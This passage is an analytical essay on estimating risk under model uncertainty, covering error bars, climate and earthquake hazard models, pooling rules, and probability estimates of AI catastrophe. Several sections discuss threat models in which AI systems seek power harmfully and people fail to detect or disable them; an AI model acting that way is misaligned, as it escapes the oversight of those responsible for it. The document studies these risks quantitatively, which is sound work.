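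Physicists' error bars have also often been too narrow. In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old published values of physical constants with later, more precise ones. Their "surprise index" is the share of new values that lie more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old ones. It should be about 2% if errors follow a normal distribution, but new values often fell outside the old error bars. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge put the speed of light at 299,776 km per second, with a stated error of 4. The actual value is about 299,792, four times the stated error away. People who estimate ranges by judgment tend to do even worse. In typical studies, 20% to 45% of true values fell outside ranges that should have contained 98% of them.

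*Statistics of past errors as source of safety factors for current models* proposes using records of past errors to widen the uncertainty of today's models. If the reported standard deviation is uncertain enough, the chance of a large error falls exponentially with the size of the error, much more slowly than under a normal distribution. In a simple case, the chance of an error of more than x standard deviations is e⁻ˣ.

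| Size of error, in reported standard deviations | Normal | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 | 4.6% | 13.5% |
| More than 4 | 0.006% | 1.8% |
| More than 6 | 0.0000002% | 0.25% |

The choice between the exponential rule and a normal distribution matters most for extreme risks. If a disaster requires an error of four standard deviations, the exponential rule gives it almost 300 times the probability that the normal distribution does.

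### Climate trends and the CMIP range

*Comparing climate models with observations* (Zeke Hausfather, The Climate Brink, December 2025) checks observed global temperature trends against the 5–95% range of trends in three generations of climate models. The observed warming since 1970 is within all three ranges. But warming since the early 2000s has exceeded the range of CMIP3, the oldest generation, and warming over the past 18 years has exceeded the range of CMIP5. CMIP6 covers the recent trend, although its average has warmed about 23% too fast since 1970. Removing the "hot models" from CMIP6 corrects most of that excess and still leaves the recent trend inside the range. In RealClimate's 2026 comparison, the spread of the screened models also fully contains the observed warming.

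Short records can make models appear to project too much or too little warming. Between 1998 and 2012 the planet seemed to warm more slowly than the models projected, but much of that gap came from natural variability and from a switch from ships to buoys for measuring ocean temperature. Recently the planet has warmed faster than the CMIP5 models projected, and this gap is larger. Hausfather thinks natural variability probably explains part of it too.

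The models' record is worse for regional patterns. In *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025) reviewed 27 features of the climate and counted ten successes, seven partial successes (usually the right direction but the wrong size), six discrepancies and four uncertain cases. The most prominent discrepancy is in the tropical Pacific, where the temperature difference between west and east has grown since 1979, while most models simulate a decrease. Of 495 simulations, only one had a trend as large as the average estimate from one set of observations, and only 20 reached the lowest estimate. For Antarctic sea ice, Roach and Polvani (2026) found that very few CMIP6 simulations reproduced either its expansion over several decades or its large decline after 2014.

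Such lists probably overstate the failure rate. Simpson and colleagues note that discrepancies are easier to publish than successes, and that anyone who checks enough regions and periods will find some discrepancies by chance. A mismatch can also come from bad observations or from wrong inputs, such as the amount of air pollution. For example, models didn't reproduce an apparent rise in extreme winter cold, but the rise disappeared when researchers allowed for changes in where the measurements came from. Still, chance is a poor explanation for a result as extreme as one in 495. The failure rate depends on the quantity, so a good record on global temperature doesn't justify giving "none of these" a small probability for rainfall in one region.

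### The Tohoku earthquake

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off Japan's Tohoku coast. Its tsunami topped 10-meter sea walls, and the disaster left more than 19,000 people dead or missing. *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) examines why the government's hazard map didn't allow for such an earthquake.

The mapmakers expected earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 8 along that part of the Japan Trench. In one area they gave a magnitude 7.5 earthquake a 99% chance within 30 years, but the actual earthquake released about 150 times as much energy. On the 2010 map, they also put the chance of strong shaking (at least "6-lower" on the Japanese scale) within 30 years at less than 0.1%, or less than once in 30,000 years, but it happened within two years.

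The map's low figures came from a structural assumption. The mapmakers divided the trench into segments and assumed that these would break separately, but five broke together. The assumption fitted a pattern seismologists had found in 1980, that magnitude 9 earthquakes occurred only where a young plate was sliding quickly under another. That pattern was a coincidence in a short record, because magnitude 9 earthquakes happen less than once a decade worldwide and instruments have measured them reliably only since about 1950.

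In 2004 an earthquake of magnitude 9.3 struck off Sumatra, where the 1980 pattern implied a maximum of about 8, and by 2007 some seismologists thought that any such trench might produce a magnitude 9. Geologists had also found deposits from a huge tsunami that hit the Tohoku area in the year 869. Seismologists could therefore have included a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku in the models behind the map, but those models left it out.

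### Bad maps or bad luck

Stein and colleagues see Tohoku as part of a wider failure of hazard maps. A map of China showed low hazard on the fault that caused the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake, which killed more than 80,000 people. Haiti's 2010 earthquake also struck on a fault mapped as low hazard. The shaking in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2011 was much stronger than the hazard map predicted for the next 10,000 years.

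The defense is that shaking must sometimes exceed the level shown on a sound probabilistic map. Many maps show the level that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, so shaking should exceed it in about a tenth of places over that time. Suppose a destructive earthquake strikes a town once in 2,000 years on average. Its chance in the next 50 years is about 2.5%, below the 10% cutoff, so a correct map may show only mild shaking there and will seem to have failed when the earthquake comes.

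Extreme cases are also easy to find after the fact. If 1,000 cities each have a one in 10,000 chance per year of a given level of shaking, and the risks are independent, one of the cities should have shaking that strong about every ten years. Stein and colleagues cite a study that found large earthquakes since 1999 had often produced much more shaking than a global map predicted. They acknowledge that the study is biased against the map because it looked only at places where large earthquakes had occurred.

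A few surprises therefore can't show that the maps are bad in general. The case against the Tohoku map is stronger because seismologists now have direct evidence that one of its main assumptions was false.

### Tests against records of shaking

A fair test has to include the places where nothing happened. By 2014, seismologists had compared several earthquake hazard maps with observations, although most of those tests could detect only gross errors. Stein and Friedrich (2014) therefore overstated the problem when they wrote that nobody had ever objectively tested the maps' predictions.

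Mak and Schorlemmer (2016) compared the United States National Seismic Hazard Maps with recent records, pooling many sites to make the test more sensitive. They used instrument records for California and shaking reports submitted online by the public for the central and eastern states. They counted the sites where shaking had reached the level that the maps forecast only once in a given period, using periods from 10 to 400 years. Because the same earthquakes shake nearby sites, they kept only about 150 well-separated sites in each region and repeated the selection 400 times.

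The observations were mostly consistent with the maps. In California, peak acceleration agreed with the forecasts, but slower shaking, with a period of one second, was mostly weaker than forecast. In the central and eastern states, where the maps rely more on expert judgment, the observations were consistent with the forecasts for longer periods, but the data couldn't be used to test the forecasts for short periods.

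A pass means only that the maps had no error large enough for the test to detect. With about 15 years of data, the test would probably detect an error if the true rate of 400-year shaking were three times the forecast. Another 15 years of data would reduce that factor only to about 2.2.

For rarer shaking, the test has almost no power. Suppose 150 independent sites each have 15 years of records, or 2,250 site-years. The expected number of sites with 400-year shaking is about 5.6, but for 30,000-year shaking it is 0.075. Even if the true rate of this rarer shaking were ten times the forecast, there would be a 47% chance of seeing none. The shaking that matters most for nuclear plants is about this rare, or rarer.

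Forecasts of smaller earthquakes are easier to check. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* tests next-day forecasts that 27 models produced from 2007 to 2018 against 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. About 95% of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes and about 95% with their magnitudes, but only two-thirds with their locations. These results are good evidence about ordinary seismic activity, but little evidence about whether several segments of a fault can break together.

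### Testing the whole ensemble

Mak and Schorlemmer tested the mean of the logic tree. Marzocchi and Jordan (2014), in *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems*, propose testing the experts' whole distribution. They treat each branch as an estimate of a long-run frequency, such as the share of years in which shaking at a site exceeds some level. They treat the weighted branches as a sample from a wider distribution that describes the experts' uncertainty about that frequency. The hypothesis they test is that the real frequency is also drawn from this wider distribution.

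Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva describe how to apply this. The analyst first defines a set of observations whose order doesn't matter, such as a series of years at one site. The next step is to fit a smooth distribution f(p) to the branches' probabilities. They use a beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1, and match its mean and variance to those of the weighted branches. The probability of k exceedances in n years is then

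P(k) = ∫ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ f(p) dp,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k years out of n. If the observed count is far out in the tail of this distribution, the ensemble fails.

Suppose the branches' yearly exceedance probabilities have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.065, and 50 years of records contain 11 exceedances. If the yearly probability were exactly 0.1, the chance of 11 or more would be 0.9%, so a test of the mean alone would probably reject the model. Under the full distribution the chance is 9%, which is no reason to reject the model. The count would have to reach 18 for that chance to fall below 1%.

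More years of records help only up to a point, because one site has only one true frequency to compare with the distribution. Even with unlimited records, this example would fail at the 1% level only if the true frequency were above about 0.3, three times the mean. Records from many sites make the test stronger, provided the models' errors differ from site to site.

Marzocchi and Jordan say a failed test reveals an "ontological error." Every branch may lack the same mechanism, the experts may have been too confident, or treating closely related models as independent could have made the distribution too narrow. The observations may also not suit the test, for example because aftershocks cluster in certain years. The test doesn't distinguish between these causes or provide a better model. Passing is weak evidence if the distribution is very wide. Mak and Schorlemmer warn that a modeler can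 make an ensemble impossible to refute by including enough uncertainty.

### Outcomes nobody has listed

All these tests concern quantities that someone thought to measure. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts can't list all the ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They contrast this with medicine, where doctors may not know how often a new drug will harm the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and what it costs. With AI, they write, many potential harms have never happened and no one has thought of them, so "probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning."

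That goes too far, because a probability doesn't require a list of causes. "More than a million deaths in one year" is a clear event whatever causes it, and an analyst can complete any list by adding "something else." But the argument does explain why the probability of "something else" is so hard to set. There is no mechanism to analyze and no past frequency to count.

Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to imagine events that nobody has yet considered. One team writes detailed catastrophe scenarios, and insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process repeats. For US insurers, the proposal follows an existing federal exercise on terrorism, which asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

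The underlying loss model adds up the cost Zᵢ of each event that occurs by time t:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the random number of events. In the simplest version, the expected yearly loss is the yearly rate of events times their average cost. Suppose underwriters give one scenario a yearly chance of one in 1,000 and a cost of $200 billion, and another a chance of one in 10,000 and a cost of $3 trillion. Together they add $500 million to the expected yearly loss. An estimate based only on past events would leave out both.

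Carpenter and colleagues recommend that the writers and the underwriters work independently, and that the scenarios describe causes and possible countermeasures in detail. They expect this to restrain both exaggerated fears and complacency, since an implausible story is easier to doubt when its steps are explicit. But a scenario as specific as a bomb at that corner at 11:00 on a certain Tuesday has almost no chance of occurring, so the underwriters have to price the whole class of attacks it represents. If two scenarios belong to overlapping classes, adding their expected losses counts some of the risk twice.

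Derbyshire and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, want to use scenarios to take risk assessments beyond probability and lead people to expect surprises. This doesn't require assigning a probability to each scenario.

Checking scenario lists against later incidents gives an estimate of how often the lists miss something, which writing more scenarios cannot do. If 6 of the next 40 serious incidents matched no scenario written beforehand, a reasonable first estimate of the chance that the next one will be unlisted would be about 15%. This estimate would apply only to incidents frequent enough to count. Catastrophes might be more likely to come from something unlisted, because people can prepare for the dangers they have thought of.

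## Which average should a decision rest on?

Analysts who use the same models and weights can still report very different risks if they average the probabilities differently. Suppose three equally weighted models estimate the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 30%.

| Rule | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Median | 1% |

An analyst using the arithmetic mean would have to cut the 30% model's weight from 33% to about 4% to reach 1.6%, and few disputes about weights are that large.

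### Linear and logarithmic pooling

The weighted arithmetic mean, or linear pooling, is the mixture formula that follows from treating the models as mutually exclusive hypotheses. If each of the three models has a one in three chance of being right, the chance of catastrophe is 10.4%, and reporting 1.6% is inconsistent with those weights.

Logarithmic pooling raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results and rescales them so that the probabilities sum to one. For a yes-or-no event,

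P = Π pᵢ^wᵢ / [ Π pᵢ^wᵢ + Π (1 − pᵢ)^wᵢ ],

which is the same as taking the weighted geometric mean of the odds. This treats the numbers as opinions to reconcile. It makes sense if several people are estimating the same probability and each is as likely to double the odds by mistake as to halve them, because such errors tend to cancel when the odds are multiplied.

The logarithmic pool is very sensitive to estimates near 0% or 100%. If the lowest of the three estimates falls from 0.1% to one in a million, the logarithmic pool drops from 1.6% to 0.16%, while the linear pool stays above 10%. A single estimate of exactly zero makes the logarithmic pool zero, whatever the others are. An estimate very close to 100% pulls it up just as strongly.

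In two large comparisons of forecasting records, the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median. That is a good reason to use it for forecasters who have studied the same question, but a weak one for models with contradictory assumptions, since a compromise between two such models may describe a world that is impossible under either.

Neither rule adds up separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a patient has a 1% chance of a disease, and two doctors each run an independent test whose result multiplies the odds by ten. Each doctor knows only their own result and estimates a 9% chance. Any average of their estimates is also 9%, but with both results the probability is about 50%.

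### What each rule keeps consistent

Suppose everyone agrees that new evidence is four times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Updating the three estimates and then taking their arithmetic mean gives 22%, but averaging first and then updating gives 32%. Logarithmic pooling gives 6% in either order.

The conflict in linear pooling comes from keeping the weights equal. If the evidence has an 80% chance of appearing when the catastrophe is coming and 20% otherwise, the 30% model predicted it best, and Bayes' theorem raises that model's weight to 0.48. With the new weights, updating each model before averaging also gives 32%. Linear pooling is consistent if the weights are probabilities that change with the evidence, but not if they are fixed measures of respect for each expert.

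Logarithmic pooling has a different problem. Its result depends on how finely the analyst divides the outcomes. Suppose two experts agree that the chance of an accident is 10%, but one assigns 9% to a minor accident and 1% to a major one, while the other does the reverse. Treating minor and major accidents as separate outcomes, logarithmic pooling gives 3.1% for each, so the total falls to 6.25%, although both experts said 10%. Linear pooling gives 5% for each and keeps the total at 10%.

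The rules also treat independent events differently. Suppose two safeguards fail independently under each of two models, with a 1% chance each under one model and 30% under the other. With equal weights, the linear pool gives each safeguard a 15.5% chance of failing and a 4.5% chance that both fail, nearly twice what independence would imply. Logarithmic pooling keeps the failures independent and gives a 0.4% chance that both fail. If one of the models is right, the linear answer is better, because the failure of one safeguard is evidence for the model in which the other is more likely to fail too.

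### Mean or percentile in seismic design

Seismic engineers have argued about a similar choice for two decades. A logic tree gives a distribution of rates for each level of shaking, but an engineer usually needs one number. McGuire, Cornell and Toro (2005), in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*, say the mean is "always preferable" as that number because it fits modern interpretations of probability and the precedents set by safety goals and cost-benefit analysis.

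In the same year, Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer argued for choosing a percentile, because a few extreme branches can dominate the mean at very low probabilities. Zanetti (2023) reports in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that engineers who use a percentile usually pick the 85th or 90th.

Suppose that each time the shaking doubles, the yearly rate falls by a factor of 100 in branches with a total weight of 0.9, but by a factor of only 10 in an extreme branch with a weight of 0.1.

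| Shaking | Rate in ordinary branches | Rate in extreme branch | Mean rate | Extreme branch's share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 g | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10% |
| 0.4 g | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 53% |
| 0.8 g | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 92% |

In Lawrence Livermore's study of US reactor sites, which included the outlying ground-motion expert, the mean hazard was generally above the 85th percentile, and at 0.8 g it was eleven times that percentile. At the Savannah River nuclear site, the mean was sensitive to roughly the top tenth of the distribution. A Department of Energy working group advised against using the mean from either this study or its rival as the only hazard curve in a risk assessment.

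If the extreme branch really has a 10% chance of being right, it should dominate the mean, because it contributes most of the risk. The objection is persuasive only if the weight is unreliable, which it often is, since experts can't easily tell a 10% chance from a 2% one. But a percentile depends on the weights too. In the example, moving from the 85th percentile to the 95th raises the rate at 0.8 g by a factor of 100, and cutting the extreme branch's weight to 0.04 would remove that increase.

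Percentiles have one technical advantage over the mean, which is that they don't depend on whether an analyst combines the branches' rates at a given level of shaking or their levels of shaking at a given rate. In this example, for a rate of one in a million per year, averaging the rates gives 0.82 g and averaging the levels of shaking gives 0.67 g, while the median is 0.57 g either way.

Another, more important advantage of the mean is that it depends less on how analysts classify uncertainty. They distinguish random variation between earthquakes from doubt about which model is right, but how they divide the two depends on how detailed the model is. The National Academies compared a simple model that scatters earthquakes at random with a detailed one that has an uncertain number of faults in uncertain places. If little is known about the faults, the mean hazard is about the same in both,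 but the percentiles differ greatly, because analysts using the detailed model class much more of the uncertainty as doubt. If a regulator required the 85th percentile, the standard would therefore depend on how detailed a model the analyst chose.

### One toss or a thousand

Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva defend percentiles with an example about coins. Tim has two biased coins, which come up heads 40% and 30% of the time. Tom has three, with rates of 70%, 70% and 80%. If someone picks a person at random and then one of that person's coins at random, the chance of heads is 54%. Repeating both picks before every toss would produce heads 54% of the time in the long run. But a building site is more like a single unknown coin tossed repeatedly. That coin's long-run rate of heads is 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, not 54%. Marzocchi and colleagues conclude that the mean isn't the true hazard and represents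 the distribution no better than the median does.

They are right that the mean isn't the long-run rate, but it can still be the right number for a decision. Someone betting on one toss should use 54%. Over 1,000 tosses of the same coin, 54% also gives the correct expected number of heads, so it is enough for any decision in which the loss is proportional to the number of heads. It isn't enough if more than 600 heads would bankrupt the bettor. With a coin known to have a rate of 54%, the chance of that is about one in 10,000. With the unknown coin it is 50%, because half the time the coin is one of Tom's.

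The mean probability is also enough only if the loss is the same under every model. Suppose one model gives a 1% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, and another gives a 10% chance of one that kills ten. With equal weights, the expected number of deaths is 5.5. Multiplying the average probability by the average death toll gives about 28.

### What regulators use

In practice, decisions mostly rest on the mean. Zanetti quotes a recent textbook that calls it the "nearly universal choice" for summarizing results. Liou and Abrahamson (2024), in *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making*, say that regulations and codes typically specify the mean for design. They suggest using higher percentiles after design, to check how a structure would perform and to plan for emergencies if the more severe estimates turn out to be correct. This division seems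 sensible, because an emergency plan is for the case in which the design estimate was too low.

The US Geological Survey built its 1996 national maps from mean hazard curves (*Open-File Report 96-532*, 1996), and its 2023 model still produces mean maps. OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps*, a set of diagnostics for the 2023 model, compares the mean and median nationwide for shaking with a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. It warns that outlying branches can dominate the mean in some areas.

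The Evans model of how fast faults slip may be one such branch. On its own, it would raise the mapped shaking by about 11% on average, while the four alternatives would each change it by less than 1%. Field, Milner and colleagues gave the Evans model a weight of only 2% in *The USGS 2023 Conterminous U.S. Time-Independent Earthquake Rupture Forecast*. That keeps its influence small in most places, but wherever a branch with that weight has ten times the rate of the others, it raises the mean rate by 18%.

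The gap between the mean and median depends on how much the branches disagree. Field and colleagues report that the standard deviation across branches ranges from 3.5% of the mean at a site near San Francisco to 170% at one in eastern Arizona. If the distributions were lognormal, the mean would be almost identical to the median at the first site and about twice the median at the second. The lognormal assumption is rough, but Kwong and Jaiswal (2023), in *Uses of epistemic uncertainties in the USGS National Seismic Hazard Models*, found that it works reasonably well for most of the cases they examined in earlier models of California and Hawaii. Field and colleagues also used a single ground-motion model, so their calculation leaves out disagreement among ground-motion models.

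### "Dissolving AI Risk"

The 2022 essay "Dissolving AI Risk" put the risk from an out-of-control AI system at about 1.6%, largely because of the average it used. The Future Fund, a philanthropic organization, had offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI, including its estimate of a 15% chance of catastrophe if developers built human-level AI. The 1.6% figure summarizes what 42 people thought in 2022, so it is useful now as an example of method and not as an estimate of the risk.

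The 42 respondents were readers of online forums about AI risk. They gave a probability for each step in a chain adapted from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. The steps include AI systems being hard to align, some systems seeking power in harmful ways, and people failing to stop them. Multiplying the average probabilities for the steps gave 18.7%.

The essay then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed to explain why astronomers see no alien civilizations. For each step, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random. It multiplied the answers together and repeated the process 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of odds across all the results was 1.6%.

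Low results are common because one low answer is enough to produce them. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and no later step can raise that, since a probability can't exceed 100%. Suppose a chain has two steps, each with an even chance of being 10% or 90%. The four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their mean is 25%, the same result an analyst would get by using 50% for each step.

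Spreading the uncertainty through a chain of independent steps doesn't lower the expected risk. The mean of the essay's 5,000 results was 9.65%, and a commenter pointed out that it should match the product of the steps' arithmetic means, which was 9.74%. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% came from the essay's use of the geometric mean of odds, both within each step and across the final products. Answers close to 100% pulled the step averages up, and results close to zero pulled the average of the final products down.

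### Replies to the essay

Critics objected that expected harm depends on the mean. One offered a bet that wins $80 or loses $20, where the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The mean chance is 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, and anyone who relied on it would turn down a good bet. Another commenter noted that 7.6% of the essay's simulations had a risk above 35%. If the simulations are taken as possible worlds, those alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall probability, so the overall probability can't be 1.6%.

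The essay's author replied that the distribution was the main point and that any single average would be misleading, and compared the situation to a house that may have been wired by a bad electrician. The yearly chance of fire is either 1% or 50%, and an owner who plans for something in between will do too much in one case and too little in the other. This is a good argument for finding out who did the wiring, but until the owner knows, the fair price of fire insurance still depends on the mean.

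The simulations also mixed answers from different people, as if someone who was pessimistic about one step were no more likely to be pessimistic about the next. Suppose one person gives each of six steps a 10% probability and another gives each 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. Picking one of their answers at random for each step gives a mean of 2.6%. In the survey the effect was smaller but still substantial.

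| | Answers mixed at random | Each person's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Some respondents skipped questions, so the two columns aren't exactly comparable. But when each person's answers are kept together, the arithmetic mean is slightly above the Future Fund's 15%.

The essay also held the structure fixed, as its author acknowledged. Every simulation required all the steps to happen. Merging some steps in a test had little effect on the geometric mean because the remaining steps still all had to happen. Other writers on AI risk think there are many routes to catastrophe and that avoiding it requires several things to go right. If the survey had asked about the conditions for avoiding catastrophe and received the same answers, the same method would have put the chance of safety at 1.6% and the risk at 98.4%.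 One critic expected a survey built on that structure to overestimate the risk as badly as the essay underestimated it, and suggested averaging over several structures. With 80% weight on the essay's chain, at its mean of 9.65%, and 20% on a structure that implied a 50% risk, the linear pool would be about 18%.

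## What these methods can offer estimates of AI catastrophe

"Dissolving AI Risk" varied the numbers in a single chain of steps. Only a few projects have combined models of AI with different structures, and some of the best-known ones forecast when powerful AI will arrive rather than whether it will cause a catastrophe. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from missing knowledge. There is little historical data, developers know things that outsiders don't, and AI systems may behave differently outside the laboratory.

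### Six anchors for one forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, drafted a report on when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as profound an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, then projected when training would become affordable as chips got cheaper, algorithms improved and spending rose.

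Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra used six "biological anchors", each a different way of inferring the amount from nature. A summary by the research group Epoch AI gives the weight she assigned to each anchor.

| Anchor | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A neural network with the brain's processing power (three versions) | 10³² to 10³⁷ | 65% |
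| The same processing power, but as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| All the activity of nervous systems during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the anchors imply | 10% |

The final row is a fallback for the possibility that every anchor is too low. It leaves out the possibility that someone finds a method that needs much less computation, so it can only delay the forecast. *Biological Anchors*, an early review, reports the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. If the fallback contributes nothing before 2100, dividing its weight among the anchors would raise the figure for 2100 to nearly 90%.

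The forecast soon moved earlier. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 35% chance by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median ten years earlier, to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared both models' inputs with Epoch AI's measurements.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back from 2026, draws on that comparison and concludes that the choice of anchors barely mattered, since keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the forecast. Cotra's largest error was to expect algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 3. Because of this and smaller errors, Cotra forecast that the computation effectively available for training would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22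 years at 3.6-fold a year and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. By comparison, an anchor wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by less than two years. With the measured growth rates, Davidson's model gives 2030.

All six anchors relied on nearly the same forecast of algorithmic progress, so no choice of weights could have corrected the mistake. Cotra had varied the part of the model that looked most doubtful and had acknowledged that algorithmic progress was the least researched part. Because the model's structure was explicit, other people could find the faulty input and replace it. But the original model had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect, which is unsurprising for a model that used single values for its most important inputs.

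Forecasters still use weighted mixtures. The AI Futures Project predicts when AI will automate coding by combining three extrapolations, based on how much AI speeds up programmers, AI developers' revenue, and the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. The project gives the speedup the most weight, partly because it is clearer how large a speedup would correspond to full automation. It relates both the speedup and task length to effective computation, so an error in forecasting computation would affect both predictions.

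### A chain with outside estimates

The usual structure for estimating the risk of catastrophe is Joseph Carlsmith's chain of six steps, whose probabilities he estimated and multiplied to get about 5%. In 2023 a research project turned the chain into an interactive model in Analytica software, which let users substitute their own probabilities or those of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report. The model then combined the result with "outside view" estimates based on comparisons with other cases. For example, the fate of other species after humans became more intelligent than them suggests a high risk, while past predictions of catastrophe that didn't come true suggest a low one.

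Users also set the weights. If the chain gives 5% and the outside view gives 1%, the combined estimate is 4% when the chain has three times the weight of the outside view, and 3% when the weights are equal. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights.

The model's outside view combined two kinds of evidence. The record of how often new technologies cause disasters gives a probability that an analyst can include in the average. The poor record of long-range forecasting is a reason to trust the chain of argument less, but it doesn't show what to believe instead. An analyst who enters it as a low estimate of the risk is assuming that the risk is low if the argument is wrong.

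A few reviewers of Carlsmith's report have no overall estimate in the model because they were reluctant to accept his six steps. Averaging the reviewers' estimates therefore leaves out some of the people with the strongest objections to that structure. The model's builders suggested adding a second model, in which survival requires several things to go right, but they had only the six-step chain.

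"Dissolving AI Risk" (2023) tested another structural change. Carlsmith's chain includes the probability of each step, but not its timing. In the paper's survey, the median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and the median date for solving the alignment problem, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, was 2060. If those dates were certain, the solution would always come too late. The new model drew dates at random from the survey answers and checked which event came first. The estimated risk from an out-of-control AI system fell from 9.8% to 6.7%, although the probabilities of the steps stayed the same.

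To see why, suppose the catastrophe is due in 2055 and the solution in 2060, and each date has an independent error with a standard deviation of ten years. The solution then comes first about 36% of the time. But the benefit depends on another structural assumption, that the solution arrives all at once and removes the risk completely. If it removed only half the risk, much of the improvement would disappear.

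### Models of cyberattacks

More recent work has concentrated on narrower risks with better data. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of attacks by people who use AI, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each has the form

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

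The chance of success is the product of the chances for each necessary step. The team first estimated these chances for attackers without AI. Experts then judged how the chances would change as AI systems could complete harder tasks from two standard tests of hacking skill.

The nine models cover different kinds of attack, so averaging them would make no sense. An analyst would add their damages to estimate a total. The models also share a template, so a mistake in it would affect all nine. For example, none of them represents in detail how defenders would respond to attackers who use AI.

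Only nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists the team approached agreed to take part. These nine worked on just one of the models, which required about 50 sets of estimates from each person, in two rounds. For the other eight models, the team had a language model play the roles of five different experts.

The team compared the human and simulated experts on the model both had worked on. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and their answers sometimes implied less than a tenth of the increase in total risk that the humans' answers did. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more closely than the humans did. This agreement could come from a common source, as it could for the language models that Kauk found clustering around 10%.

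The team combined its human experts' answers well. Each simulation used all the answers from one randomly chosen expert, which avoided mixing different people's answers, as "Dissolving AI Risk" did, and so lowering the result. The team also advises against using the exact numbers for decisions and suggests that comparisons between risks may be more useful, but some of the comparisons are doubtful too. In two of the nine scenarios, AI at its 2025 level appeared to reduce the risk, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those used for attackers without AI, which cut off the long upper tail and lowered the mean.

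### Layers that depend on each other

Simple multiplication can also hide how the parts of a model are related. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) examines a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which AI destroys humanity only if four layers of protection fail. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If neither happens, the AI systems might have safe goals, or people might detect and disable the dangerous ones. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

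Grossi objects that the best way to oversee powerful AI systems may be to use other AI systems, which works only if those systems are safe. If half of the possible success in oversight depends on safe AI, the chance that oversight fails once the safe-goals layer has failed is 75% rather than 50%, and the total rises to 9.4%. If oversight can also depend on a successful ban, the total is 10.4%.

This is a fair warning to anyone who fills in 50% out of ignorance. But the original formula already uses the probability that oversight fails given that the other layers have failed, so someone who had considered that condition and still chose 50% would have no reason to change the estimate. The formula is correct, but people may overlook the condition and estimate only how likely oversight is to fail in general.

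Grossi also doubts that anyone can set a probability for surviving in some way not on the list. Adding one such layer with a 50% chance of failing halves the 6.25% to 3.1%. Adding four instead, each with a 50% chance of failing, reduces it to 0.4%. Grossi concludes that analysts can't justify even a range. But they can justify a range of zero to 6.25% if the other numbers are right, because extra ways to survive can't raise the risk. That range is little help to someone who needs to know which end the risk is nearer, and the other numbers may be wrong as well.

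Grossi also objects that an attempt to ban research could fail and leave people less able to oversee AI, because safety research had stopped while someone kept developing the technology. This objection is harder to answer with a formula, because the chance that one layer holds then depends on whether people tried to use another, and a list of successes and failures doesn't record whether they tried.

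### Does convergence raise confidence?

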